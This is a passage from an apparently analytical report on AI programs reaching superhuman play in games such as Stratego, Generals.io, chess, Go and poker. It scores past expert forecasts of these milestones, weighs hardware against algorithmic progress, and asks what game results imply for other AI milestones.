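| Sébastien Crot (3) | Without search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Without search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
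| Pim Niemeijer (1) | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The first series against Niemeijer is weak evidence, because an equal player would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time. The combined record of 122 wins and 64 losses is much stronger evidence. The evidence for superhuman play covers more top players in Barrage than in the full game.

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to play cards in the right order. Each can see everyone's cards except their own, and they can give each other only limited hints. The maximum score is 25. Ataraxos averaged 24.65 with two players and 24.86 with three. It got a perfect score in 78 percent of two-player games, 90 percent of three-player games and 58 percent of five-player games. These were the best results of any program.

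Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, faces two others who cooperate without seeing each other's cards. Ataraxos beat the best earlier program, PerfectDou, by 0.2 points per deal over 10,000 deals, with the programs swapping roles on the same cards. The researchers did not test Ataraxos against people in either Hanabi or dou dizhu, so it holds records among programs in those games but has not been shown to be superhuman.

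### Generals.io

Generals.io is an online war game in which each player's army grows over time and tries to capture the enemy's base. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it, and they move simultaneously, once every half second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned the two-player version in seven days on four graphics processors.

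The program learned only from wins and losses in games against itself. At first this did not work on full-size maps, because a program that moves at random almost never finds the enemy base. The researchers therefore began with the two bases 2 to 6 squares apart and moved them farther apart as the program improved. They also borrowed two techniques from Ataraxos. The final program uses an average of the network's weights over many rounds of training, and it learned only from moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. Unlike Ataraxos, it doesn't search during play.

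It beat Mithraaaa, whom other players regard as the best ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, by 32 to 18. An evenly matched player would do that well against shimatetsu about 3 percent of the time and almost never against Mithraaaa. In a two-month trial on the public site, it won 82.5 percent of 1,147 games and finished first in all ten weekly rankings.

These results come from far more games than the Stratego match, but speed may account for part of the program's advantage. The program and its human opponents have the same limit of one move per half second, but a human has to read the map, decide and press a key in that time. The scores show that the program is superhuman at the game as people play it, but not how it would do if everyone had longer to think.

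### Mahjong and bridge

In 2019 Microsoft's Suphx reached tenth dan, a rank very few people attain, on the Japanese mahjong site Tenhou. Tencent's LuckyJ reached the same rank in 2023. Suphx ranked above 99.99 percent of the site's rated players, but Tenhou reserved its top room for humans, so Suphx earned its rank in the room below. Suphx was clearly a very strong player, but the evidence that it was better than the best humans is weaker.

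As of 2025, no bridge program seems to have beaten a leading pair at the whole game. In March 2022, NooK, from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions in Paris at one part of the game, winning 67 of 80 sets of ten deals. The match left out the bidding, in which partners exchange information about their cards, and NooK never had to defend. NooK and the champions played the same hands against the same computer opponents, which were weaker than human experts.

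## What experts predicted and what happened

Experts have predicted game milestones both too early and too late. In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, expected a computer to become chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Jonathan Schaeffer wrote in 2001 that champion-level Go would take many decades, but it took 15 years. People remember such forecasts partly because they failed. Specialists in game programs also published two broad sets of forecasts, for 2000 and 2010, and most of those that can be scored were right.

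### A chess champion within ten years

Simon announced the chess prediction in a speech he wrote with Newell and gave at a meeting of operations researchers in 1957. He said that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept it from competing, according to the blog Conversable Economist, which quotes the speech. He also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

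Herbert Simon and Allen Newell thought that researchers were starting to understand how people solve problems for which no systematic method exists, and that computers could be programmed to do the same. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that proved mathematical theorems. Another program played reasonable checkers, several could play rudimentary chess, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon cautioned that successful examples were "still very few".

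Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, mostly by examining enormous numbers of positions and hardly at all by imitating human problem-solving. The forecast was wrong about the date and largely wrong about the method. Its caveat that the rules might bar a computer from competing was more perceptive, since Chinook was excluded from the human checkers title.

Simon never took the forecast back. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. He didn't explain what made them successful. A computer did eventually beat the chess champion, but it took four times as long as he had predicted.

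The international master David Levy bet in 1968 that no chess program would win a match against him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 after beating the best program of the day. His win is little evidence of how well he could predict when a program would beat him, because Deep Thought did not do so until 1989 and he would also have won a 20-year bet.

Levy did worse with bridge. According to Allis, Levy predicted in 1989 that existing technology was enough to build a world-champion bridge program based on brute-force search. Nobody seems to have built one that plays the whole game at that level. Zia Mahmood, a leading bridge player, made the opposite bet in 1990, offering £1 million to anyone whose program could beat him. He withdrew the offer after a close exhibition match in 1998 against GIB, the best bridge program of the time. Had he left it open, probably no program would have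 won the prize for at least another 25 years, though the money might have persuaded more people to try.

### "Unlikely that we will ever be able to do so"

In 1997 Koller and Pfeffer wrote that researchers were nowhere close to solving huge games such as full-scale poker, and that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so". Bowling and colleagues quoted that line when they announced that they had solved limit hold 'em. Koller and Pfeffer had reason to be pessimistic, because limit hold 'em has about two trillion times as many states as the largest poker games they had solved.

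The 1997 forecast was right that researchers were nowhere close to solving a game like hold 'em, but wrong about whether they ever would. Eight years later, the largest poker game solved was still only Rhode Island hold 'em. As Bowling and colleagues point out, alpha-beta pruning dates from the 1950s, while Koller and Megiddo published their first efficient technique for hidden-information games in 1992. The forecast therefore rested on five years of experience with one method. Researchers did not publish counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) until 2007.

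"Full-scale poker" is also vague. Limit hold 'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, and it took 18 years to solve. No-limit hold 'em is still unsolved, so for most of the poker that people play, the forecast has not yet been proved wrong.

### A hundred years, many decades, ten years

Shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut suggested that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go, but it took 19 years.

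Schaeffer, an expert on game programs, wrote in 2001 that champion-level Go would need "many decades of research and development", citing Martin Müller, who had written a Go program. The best programs had a claimed rank of 3 kyu, a middling amateur grade, but most experts thought they were about five grades weaker. Alpha-beta search had failed in Go, and nobody had found another method to build a program around. One developer listed more than 50 components that a strong program would need, few of them easy to write.

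Schaeffer also wrote in his article that Monte Carlo simulation and temporal-difference learning were likely to become more important soon. In temporal-difference learning, a program plays itself and corrects each evaluation using the ones that follow it. Close relatives of both techniques, Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo's value network, later made Go programs strong, though Schaeffer had thought that was decades away. He also thought champion-level shogi, or Japanese chess, was a few decades away, but it took about 16 years.

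Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that a program would need about ten more years to beat a top player without a handicap, though he said he disliked making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later.

### Forecasts for 2000

In *Which games will survive?* (1991), Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg published forecasts they had made in 1990 for 15 games. They used their five-grade scale: amateur, grand master, world champion, over champion and solved. Two of the forecasts cannot test their foresight because the games had already been solved. Connect-four was solved in 1988, partly by Allis. Qubic, a three-dimensional form of tic-tac-toe, was solved in 1980, although the forecasters did not know it.

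In the table, a forecast is right if programs had reached the predicted grade by 2000 but not the next one. It is too early if they had not reached the predicted grade, and too late if they had reached the next one.

| Game | Forecast for 2000 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine men's morris | Solved | Solved in 1993 | Right |
| Go-moku (five in a row) | Solved | Solved in 1992 | Right |
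| Awari | Solved | Solved in 2002 | Too early |
| Checkers | Over champion | Rated 200 points above the best human by 1997 | Right |
| Othello | Over champion | Beat the champion 6–0 in 1997 | Right |
| Scrabble | Over champion | Beat a top player 9–5 in 1998 | Right |
| Backgammon | Over champion | About equal to the champion in 1998 | Too early |
| Renju (go-moku with limits on the first player) | Over champion | One version solved in 2000, the professional version not | Unclear |
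| Chess | World champion | Beat the champion in 1997, not clearly superhuman until about 2006 | Right |
| Draughts (checkers on a 10×10 board) | World champion | Ranked about 40th in 1994, level in 2000 uncertain | Unclear |
| Chinese chess | Grand master | Professional level by 2007, level in 2000 uncertain | Unclear |
| Bridge | Grand master | Excellent card play by 1998, but weaker bidding | Unclear |
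| Go | Amateur | Amateur | Right |

Seven of the forecasts were right, two were too early and none was too late. The other four are hard to score. The renju forecast was a compromise, because Allis expected programs to solve the version without opening restrictions but only to reach grand-master level in the professional version. By 1994 he thought the bridge forecast had been somewhat optimistic.

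The Scrabble result is less certain than the score suggests, because a program only as good as its opponent would win at least nine of 14 games about one time in five. An analysis of the moves is better evidence. It found that the program, Maven, lost about nine points a game through mistakes, while its opponent lost about 40.

Some of these forecasts were easy. Othello programs had played at about the champion's level since 1980, so ten more years of faster computers were likely to put them ahead. The forecasters could also affect the results, as Allis did when he solved go-moku two years after predicting it would be solved.

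### Forecasts for 2010

Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck published a second set of forecasts in 2002. Hsu (2013) reproduced their table on a lecture slide in *Games solved*. The grades for Hex, Amazons and Lines of Action are unclear on the slide, which leaves 12 games with clear grades.

| Game | Forecast for 2010 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awari | Solved | Solved in 2002 | Right |
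| Checkers | Solved | Solved in 2007 | Right |
| Othello | Solved | Solved in 2023 | Too early |
| Chess | Over champion | Superhuman by about 2006 | Right |
| Scrabble | Over champion | Probably superhuman since 1998 | Right |
| Backgammon | Over champion | Probably superhuman by about 2002 | Right |
| Draughts | Over champion | Still in doubt around 2012 | Too early |
| Go on a 9×9 board | World champion | Level in 2010 uncertain | Unclear |
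| Chinese chess | World champion | Professional 7-dan level from 2007 | Unclear |
| Bridge | Grand master | Near-expert card play by 2009, bidding uncertain | Unclear |
| Shogi | Grand master | Beat a professional from the women's league in 2010 | Right |
| Go | Amateur | Amateur 1-dan level in 2010 | Right |

Again, seven forecasts were right, two were too early, none were too late and three were unclear. The Othello forecast was off by 13 years. Discover's *Computer Scientist Solves The Game of Othello* (2023) described Othello as the largest game anyone had solved. In draughts, *Schwarzman versus Maximus*, written around 2012, doubted that programs could surpass the world champion unless they improved at strategic play. Top players sometimes sacrificed pieces for an advantage that might take 20 moves to appear, much further ahead than any program could search.

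Across the two sets, 14 of the 18 forecasts with a clear outcome were right (78 percent). If the seven unclear ones were all wrong, 14 of 25 would be right (56 percent). All four clear misses were too optimistic, unlike the famous forecasts about Go.

The scale's broad grades make these results look better than they are. Go programs played like weak club players in the early 1990s and had reached the first of the expert amateur grades by 2010, yet "amateur" was correct both times. The ten-year limit had the same effect. Someone who expected Go to take many decades would have made the same correct forecast for 2010 as someone who expected it to take 16 years, and their forecasts would have differed only for 2020.

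### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers avoid a different bias, since most respondents do not work on the games in question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a large 2016 survey of machine learning researchers that covered dozens of tasks, including three well-known games. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives two sets of summary dates for the survey, which differ by about a year.

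One question was when AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The researchers gave this a 50 percent chance by early 2020 in one set of dates and by mid-2021 in the other. *Atari early*, an article on how the forecasts were turning out, gives a median answer of three years, or 2019. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold 'em in 2019, so the forecast was about right or slightly too late. Pluribus never entered the World Series, but winning it would have proved little because a single tournament depends so heavily on luck.

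Experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of reaching the milestone for the video game StarCraft by mid-2022 or early 2023. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked nearly all human players but did not clearly beat the best of them. *Atari early* described the prediction as close to coming true but not yet resolved as stated.

In the survey, researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of reaching the milestone for Angry Birds, a game about knocking down structures with a slingshot, by the second half of 2020. *Atari early* found that programs had not yet reached human level, although the game looks far easier than poker or StarCraft. When researchers answered the question again in 2019, they moved the date to late 2022. The survey may have influenced the result, because the organizers of an Angry Birds contest cited it as a reason to do better.

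Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* scored the survey's near-term forecasts, most of which were not about games. It used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The surveyed researchers scored 0.21. A forecaster who gave every event a 70 percent chance would get the same score if 70 percent of the events happened.

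This score is a little better than guessing, but it depends on debatable judgments. It was 0.19 until Rethink Priorities revised its judgments on StarCraft and one other milestone. According to the post, its author worked quickly, and accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to distant ones.

Later surveys are harder to use for games. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2022 and 2023 surveys repeated all 32 tasks from 2016, whether or not the organizers thought AI had already achieved them. As a result, some respondents in 2023 gave future dates for tasks that AI had, on a reasonable reading, already achieved. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Because a year had also passed, the average expected wait shrank by two years.

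### Known methods and missing ideas

The number of possible positions is an obvious guide to how soon a game will be solved, but a poor one.

| Game | Possible positions | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Awari | 10^12 | 2002 |
| Connect-four | 10^14 | 1988 |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 2007 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 2023 |
| Qubic | 10^30 | 1980 |
| Go-moku | 10^105 | 1992 |

The two largest games were solved long before Othello because players can win them with threats. A go-moku player who has four stones in a row, with room for a fifth, forces the opponent to block at once. A program that looks for a win through such threats needs to consider only a few replies at each step, instead of more than 200. Othello has no comparable shortcut. *Solving games* similarly argues that whether a game can be solved depends heavily on which solving techniques apply to it.

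When researchers already had a method that worked, they could often estimate how much more computing it needed. Allis estimated that awari has about 10^12 positions and calculated that a complete database would fit on two terabytes of disk. He expected suitable hardware within several years. The 2002 computation covered 889 billion positions, Müller reports, which was close to Allis's estimate. The forecast of a solution by 2000 was two years off.

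Chess allowed a similar calculation. In 1994 Deep Thought had a rating of about 2550, and IBM was planning Deep Blue as the equivalent of 1,000 Deep Thoughts. Kasparov's rating never exceeded 2851, so the program needed to gain about 300 points. If each extra half-move of search added only 100 points, half of Thompson's estimate, Deep Blue would need to search three half-moves deeper. Each half-move required a machine five or six times as fast, so a machine 125 to 216 times as fast would be enough, and IBM's plan left a good margin for problems.

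Van den Herik forecast in 1983 that a program would beat the world chess champion before 2000, and he was right. In 1994, Allis thought it unclear whether this would happen within ten years, because grandmasters recognized long-term patterns that programs could not find by searching a few half-moves deeper. Programs did have this weakness, but faster search made up for it within three years.

In the 1990s, experts could not use computer speed to calculate when programs would beat humans at Go, because faster computers did not help the existing programs much. Allis predicted that humans would stay ahead for at least ten years, and perhaps much longer. He noted that a beginner who had played a few hundred games could beat the best program, because people learned patterns from experience and programs did not. He recommended using Go to study that problem. AlphaGo succeeded 22 years later by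 learning from examples and from its own games.

Simon and Newell also relied on ideas nobody had yet had, but they assumed these would come quickly. Koller and Pfeffer, Hut, and Schaeffer assumed they would not. None of them had much to base a date on. A forecaster in that position can say what is missing, as Allis did, and can reasonably predict no success in the next few years. Predicting no success "ever" or for "a hundred years" is a much stronger claim, because it also rules out ideas nobody has thought of.

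Coulom's forecast of ten more years shows that predictions can fail even when progress is measurable. According to Hsu, a Go program beat a professional in 2008 with an eight-stone handicap, and in 2012 the program Zen won with four. A straight line through these two results reaches an even game in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee, but this is mostly a coincidence. The games were against different professionals, and in 2013 Crazy Stone still received four stones, so progress seemed to have slowed. Coulom's forecast was a sensible guess for Monte Carlo search on its own, but neural networks made it obsolete almost immediately.

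Forecasts based on known methods can also fail because nobody does the work. Allis wrote in 1994 that Othello could be solved in the coming decades only if someone discovered a hidden structure in the game. The forecasters of 2002 expected a solution by 2010. It came in 2023, from a very large search and without such a discovery. The work was done mostly in one employee's time for personal projects. Allis also expected Chinese chess to trail Western chess by several years, mainly because fewer people were working on it.

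## How long the milestones took, by different measures

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the pace of AI progress, gives two dates for superhuman chess. It estimates that chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, ending in 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest any human had reached. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* instead uses Deep Blue's win in 1997, which would make it 40 years. The choice of starting point can matter even more. Solving limit hold 'em took 87 years counted from the theory behind it, 12 from the first program that approximated a solution, and 7 from the publication of the algorithm that led to the solution.

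### From beginner to superhuman

The table uses AI Impacts' dates for every game except limit hold 'em, where the dates are those of the University of Alberta's programs.

| Game | First program | Beginner level | Superhuman level | Years from beginner to superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1951 | About 1956, by 1961 at the latest | 1994 | About 38, at least 33 |
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
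| Go | 1968 | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Limit hold 'em | 1997 (Alberta's first) | By 2003 | 2008 | At least 5 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | Not reached; high professional level in 2018 | About 21 to professional level |

The starting dates are the weakest part of these figures. The chess estimate relies on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which gives a machine of 1957 a rating of about 800 without naming a source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, years before the first complete chess program. In Go, the early levels are informed guesses from a Go wiki and from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program. Fotland warned that early programs seldom played in tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace could establish only that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. Since the first Go program dates from 1968, the climb from that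 level took between 30 and 49 years.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes most of its checkers dates from Wikipedia and warns that Wikipedia's accounts conflict. It bases its claim that Samuel's program had reached beginner level by 1956 partly on a 15-point rise in IBM's share price when the company showed the program to shareholders, which is weak evidence of how well the program played. The end date is also a little early, because Chinook became champion in 1994 after six draws and the good evidence that it was superhuman comes from the following two years.

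*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its starting date on private discussions with people who write StarCraft programs. The 21 years also span two games, because DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, a strong professional, 5–0. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agreed with critics who thought it had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human can. The following summer AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15 percent of 90,000 players on the European servers, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, so about 135 players could have been at its level or above.

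The quality of the moves gives some support to the earlier date for chess. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan compared the moves in famous matches with the choices of a later program, Rybka 3, and converted each player's accuracy into a rating. Deep Blue's moves rated 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, while Kasparov's rated 2610 and 2585. Each figure has a margin of error of about 200 points or more, but the gap over both matches is probably too large to be luck. However, the method favors computer-like moves, and Kasparov seems to have played well below his usual standard. His rating peaked at 2851, so at his best he would have been about level with Deep Blue. This is consistent with computers having caught up with the champion by 1997 and being clearly ahead by 2006.

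Chess and Go may have taken similar total times, but going from strong human play to superhuman play took much longer in chess. In the early 1980s, Cray Blitz and Belle became the first programs rated above 2200, the usual threshold for a chess master. Chess programs took more than 20 years from then to become superhuman. Go programs reached the first of the expert amateur grades in about 2010 and were superhuman seven years later. The two starting levels are only roughly comparable, but the difference in time is too large to be explained by that alone.

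The three long climbs in the table overlapped for decades, and all began on computers that were extremely slow by later standards, so the table is weak evidence that such a climb generally takes 30 to 50 years. People who started on limit hold 'em in the 1990s had much faster machines and could borrow methods from the older games, which would make their climb shorter even if the game were no easier.

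### Four clocks for solving poker

Limit hold 'em and checkers are the best pair for comparing times to a solution, because groups at the same university solved both.

| Clock starts with | Checkers, solved in 2007 | Limit hold 'em, solved in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a solution exists | 1913: 94 years | 1928: 87 years |
| Alberta's first program | 1989: 18 years | 1997: 18 years |
| First work toward a solution | 1989: 18 years | 2003: 12 years |
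| Program beats the champion or professionals | 1994: 13 years | 2008: 7 years |

The first row starts with two theorems. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that finite two-player games of perfect information, such as checkers, can in principle be solved. John von Neumann proved the corresponding result in 1928 for games with hidden information, where the players may have to choose at random. Neither had a computer, so most of the 94 years for checkers and the 87 years for heads-up limit hold 'em was a wait for machines and for methods to run on them.

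The 12 years from 2003, when the Alberta group built PsOpti1 from approximate solutions to simplified versions of the game, are a better measure of how long poker took once people were working on it. They include the group's three failed attempts at a full solution. Counting from the publication of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) in 2007 gives seven years, but that starting point is justified only in hindsight, because nobody knew then that a descendant of CFR would solve the game.

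Bowling and colleagues note that Polaris won the first meaningful match against poker professionals 17 years after Chinook first won a game against Tinsley, and they call this slow progress despite a great deal of effort. Some of that gap reflects poker's later start. Counting from their first program for each game, the Alberta researchers took five years to win the checkers title and 11 to beat poker professionals. Solving checkers then took another 13 years and solving poker another seven, so each game took 18 years in all.

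### The size of the games solved

The dates of milestones don't show whether progress toward them was steady. Another measure for poker is the size of the largest game solved, counted in information sets after merging those that are equivalent by symmetry.

| Year | Game | Method | Information sets | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rhode Island hold 'em | Linear programming | 3.94 × 10^6 | |
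| 2007 | Simplified limit hold 'em | CFR | 5.7 × 10^7 | 3.8 times |
| 2012 | Simplified limit hold 'em | CFR | 3.8 × 10^10 | 3.7 times |
| 2014 | Full limit hold 'em | CFR+ | 1.38 × 10^13 | 19 times |

From 2005 to 2012, the size of the game solved grew by a factor of about 9,600, or 13.2 doublings, which is one every 6.3 months. Full limit hold 'em is 363 times as large as the game solved in 2012, or another 8.5 doublings. At the old pace these would have taken 54 months, until mid-2016, so the solution came about two years ahead of the trend. A line through only the first two rows also reaches limit hold 'em in 2016, although the method changed completely between them.

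The trend is less solid than this agreement suggests. Only the last row is a game that people play. The two before it are abstractions, whose solutions can be far from perfect in the real game. Researchers chose the size of these abstractions based on the computers they had and what they wanted the strategy for. The results also differ in how close they came to perfect play, since linear programming gives an exact solution and CFR an approximate one.

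Much of the last step came from using more computing power. Eric Jackson set the 2012 record with Slumbot, a program designed to run on ordinary computers, while the Alberta team used a cluster of 200 machines for more than two months. If someone had used a similar cluster in 2012, the record that year might have been much higher and the jump in 2014 much smaller. Faster convergence and better compression made the calculation possible, but they explain only part of the progress over those two years. The lead could also be off by several months because the sources give only the year of each result.

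### Exploitability and match results

Size doesn't show how well the resulting programs played. Bowling and colleagues measured this for their group's older programs by calculating each strategy's exploitability and having it play against Cepheus. Most of the programs played two million games with duplicate deals. Hyperborean was the group's entry in the annual computer poker competition.

| Year | Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
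|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | PsOpti4 | Too slow to calculate | 75 ± 24 |
| 2007 | Hyperborean | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| 2008 | Hyperborean | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| 2009 | Hyperborean | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| 2010 | Hyperborean | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| 2011 | Hyperborean | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| 2012 | CFR-BR | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| 2014 | Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

The best opponent would have won 106 mbb/g from the 2011 program, more than 100 times the threshold for calling the game essentially solved. The last column, which shows results against an almost perfect player, makes progress look fairly smooth and nearly complete by then, with the program losing only 8 mbb/g.

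The two measures gave very different results for the 2009 program. Its developers solved its abstraction in separate fragments so that they could use a much more detailed one than would otherwise have fit. This improved the program's results against Cepheus but left gaps that a suitable opponent could exploit. Its exploitability rose to 441 mbb/g, more than half of what a player loses by folding every hand, although Cepheus won only 4 percent of that 441 mbb/g.

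Cepheus won so little because it does not adapt to its opponents. An exploitability calculation, by contrast, uses the best possible opponent, which is given the program's whole strategy in advance. The other competition programs didn't have their opponents' strategies either, and the best of them beat each other only by tiny margins.

In an ordinary match of 100,000 hands, the margin of error is 31 mbb/g. Of these programs, only PsOpti4 lost to Cepheus by more than that, so the other losses were too small to distinguish from luck. With a standard deviation of five big blinds per hand, it would take about 1.1 million hands to reduce the margin to the 9.2 mbb/g that CFR-BR lost. A person playing 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day would need almost 16 months to play that many.

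CFR-BR and the 2011 program used the same abstraction, but CFR-BR searched it for the least exploitable strategy. This cut exploitability by almost two-thirds, yet the two programs' results against Cepheus are too close to tell apart. Researchers could not have seen an improvement like this before 2011, when they found a practical way to calculate exploitability.

Measuring progress by exploitability also changes the estimate of how early the solution came. Between 2007 and 2012, exploitability halved about every 20 months. At that pace it would have fallen below 1 mbb/g in late 2020, which makes Cepheus more than six years early, compared with two years when progress is measured by the size of games. But if the trend is measured from the bad result of 2009, exploitability halves every 10 months and reaches the threshold in 2016. The data points are too few and uneven to show which trend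 was real. Neither projection allows for the limits of abstraction, which might have stopped progress before 1 mbb/g.

### Hardware against algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimates that chess programs improved fairly steadily, by around 50 rating points a year over four decades, and that Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year over three decades. Progress in Go varied more from year to year. In a series of challenge matches that ran until 2000, the handicap at which programs could beat strong young players fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in three other years.

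Faster computers and better programs both contributed. Grace estimated how much a program gains when its hardware doubles in speed, multiplied this by the growth in hardware, and credited the rest to software. In both chess and Go, the noisy data were consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Grace considered such estimates of progress optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast.

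In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the ratings of chess and Go programs with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings and 49 percent in Go ratings.

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, used two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021, to estimate how much of the engine's progress came from faster hardware. A good home processor became about eight times as fast over those years, and running the old version eight times as fast raised its rating by 189 points. The new version was 379 points stronger than the old one on a list that compares many programs, and 631 points stronger when Stockfish versions played only each other,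 which exaggerates differences. Dividing 189 by these figures, Hippke credited hardware with 30 to 50 percent of the progress.

That calculation overstates hardware's share. The 379 and 631 points are differences between versions on equal hardware, so they come from software alone. Faster hardware adds another 189 points, so its share is lower, between 23 and 33 percent. Hippke tested only fast games, so the split could be different at tournament speed.

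| Study | Game and period | Credited to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | Chess, about four decades to 2013 | About half of progress |
| Grace | Go, about three decades to 2013 | About half of progress |
| Thompson and colleagues | Chess, 1957–2019 | 88% of variation in ratings |
| Thompson and colleagues | Go, since 1990 | 49% of variation in ratings |
| Hippke | Chess, 2013–2021 | 30–50% of progress, or 23–33% as corrected above |

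The 88 percent figure doesn't reliably measure computing's share of progress, because programs became cleverer over the same years in which computers became faster, and comparing ratings with computing power attributes both gains to computing. Engineers have shown by experiment that more computing makes programs better, as Thompson and colleagues reply, but this doesn't show how much of the total gain came from computing. The computing power used by chess programs grew by 38 percent a year. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, this would account for 34 of the 37.6 points that the programs in their data gained per year. The Deep Blue team had planned on only 200 points for a tenfold increase, which would account for 28 points, or about three-quarters of the yearly gain.

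The answer also depends on the period, because each doubling of speed helps less than the one before. In the comments on Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Hippke put the gain from a doubling at about 300 points for a program with very little computing power, 70 at ordinary speeds, and 30 after about ten doublings. Faster hardware therefore contributed more in the early decades than it does now.

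Another problem, raised in Christiano's post, is that programmers write software for the computers of their own time. A new program may beat an old one partly because it makes better use of a fast machine, an advantage that would have been worth little when machines were slow. Christiano therefore proposed two tests, the first of which measures how little computing the new program needs to beat the old one at the old program's level. The second measures how much computing the old program needs to catch up with the new one, and will usually make software progress look larger.

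Results of the first kind are impressive enough. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program reached Kasparov's level while running at the speed of a 1994 home computer, so with better software, nobody would have needed a supercomputer to beat him. Regan mentions another in which a smartphone program easily beat one from ten years earlier, even though the older program had hardware 50 times as fast.

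Neural networks make it harder to separate progress in hardware from progress in software. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) tracks how efficiently Stockfish uses computing power and finds a sudden jump in 2020, when the program began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The network counts as better software because it makes Stockfish stronger on the same machine, but training it takes more computing than developers in the 1990s could have afforded. Similarly, *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that running AlphaGo on a cluster of machines added only about 200 points, but this leaves out the computing used to train its networks.

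Improvements in hardware and software make a milestone cheaper to repeat after a program first reaches it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) observes that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world chess champion. Phones reached about that level in 2009, when Pocket Fritz scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament. By Regan's measure, its moves rated 2905 and Deep Blue's rated 2850, a difference well within the margin of error. Going from a supercomputer to a phone took 12 years, less than a third of the time from the first complete chess program to Deep Blue's victory.

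Nobody seems to have published a similar split for poker, and a percentage would not mean much there. The largest game solved grew by a factor of 3.5 million between 2005 and 2014. If computers doubled in power every 18 months, they became only 64 times as powerful in those nine years. Linear programming, the method used in 2005, would have needed far too much memory for limit hold 'em, so faster computers alone could not have solved the game. But even CFR+ needed thousands of processors to finish within months.

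## What game milestones can and cannot say about other AI milestones

People draw conflicting conclusions from the history of game programs. Some argue that since games took decades, harder tasks will take even longer. Others argue that experts underestimated progress in Go and poker, so their doubts about other tasks deserve little weight. Still others argue that since programs improved slowly from beginner to champion, people will have plenty of warning before AI overtakes them at anything else.

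### Games took decades, and real work is harder

The case for late dates has three premises:

1. Programs took decades to become superhuman at chess, checkers and Go.
2. Games are easier for machines than real work, because they have fixed rules and clear scores.
3. Harder tasks take longer.

The main objection is that how long a task takes depends on more than its difficulty. People who wrote chess and checkers programs in the 1950s had to wait for faster computers and invent most of their methods. Anyone who takes up a new task today already has those computers and methods. The amount of effort also differs. One person solved Othello largely as a personal project, while companies now spend vast sums on general AI systems.

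Results outside games support the objection. In *Remote Labor Index*, published in October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced a test of AI agents on paid freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent.

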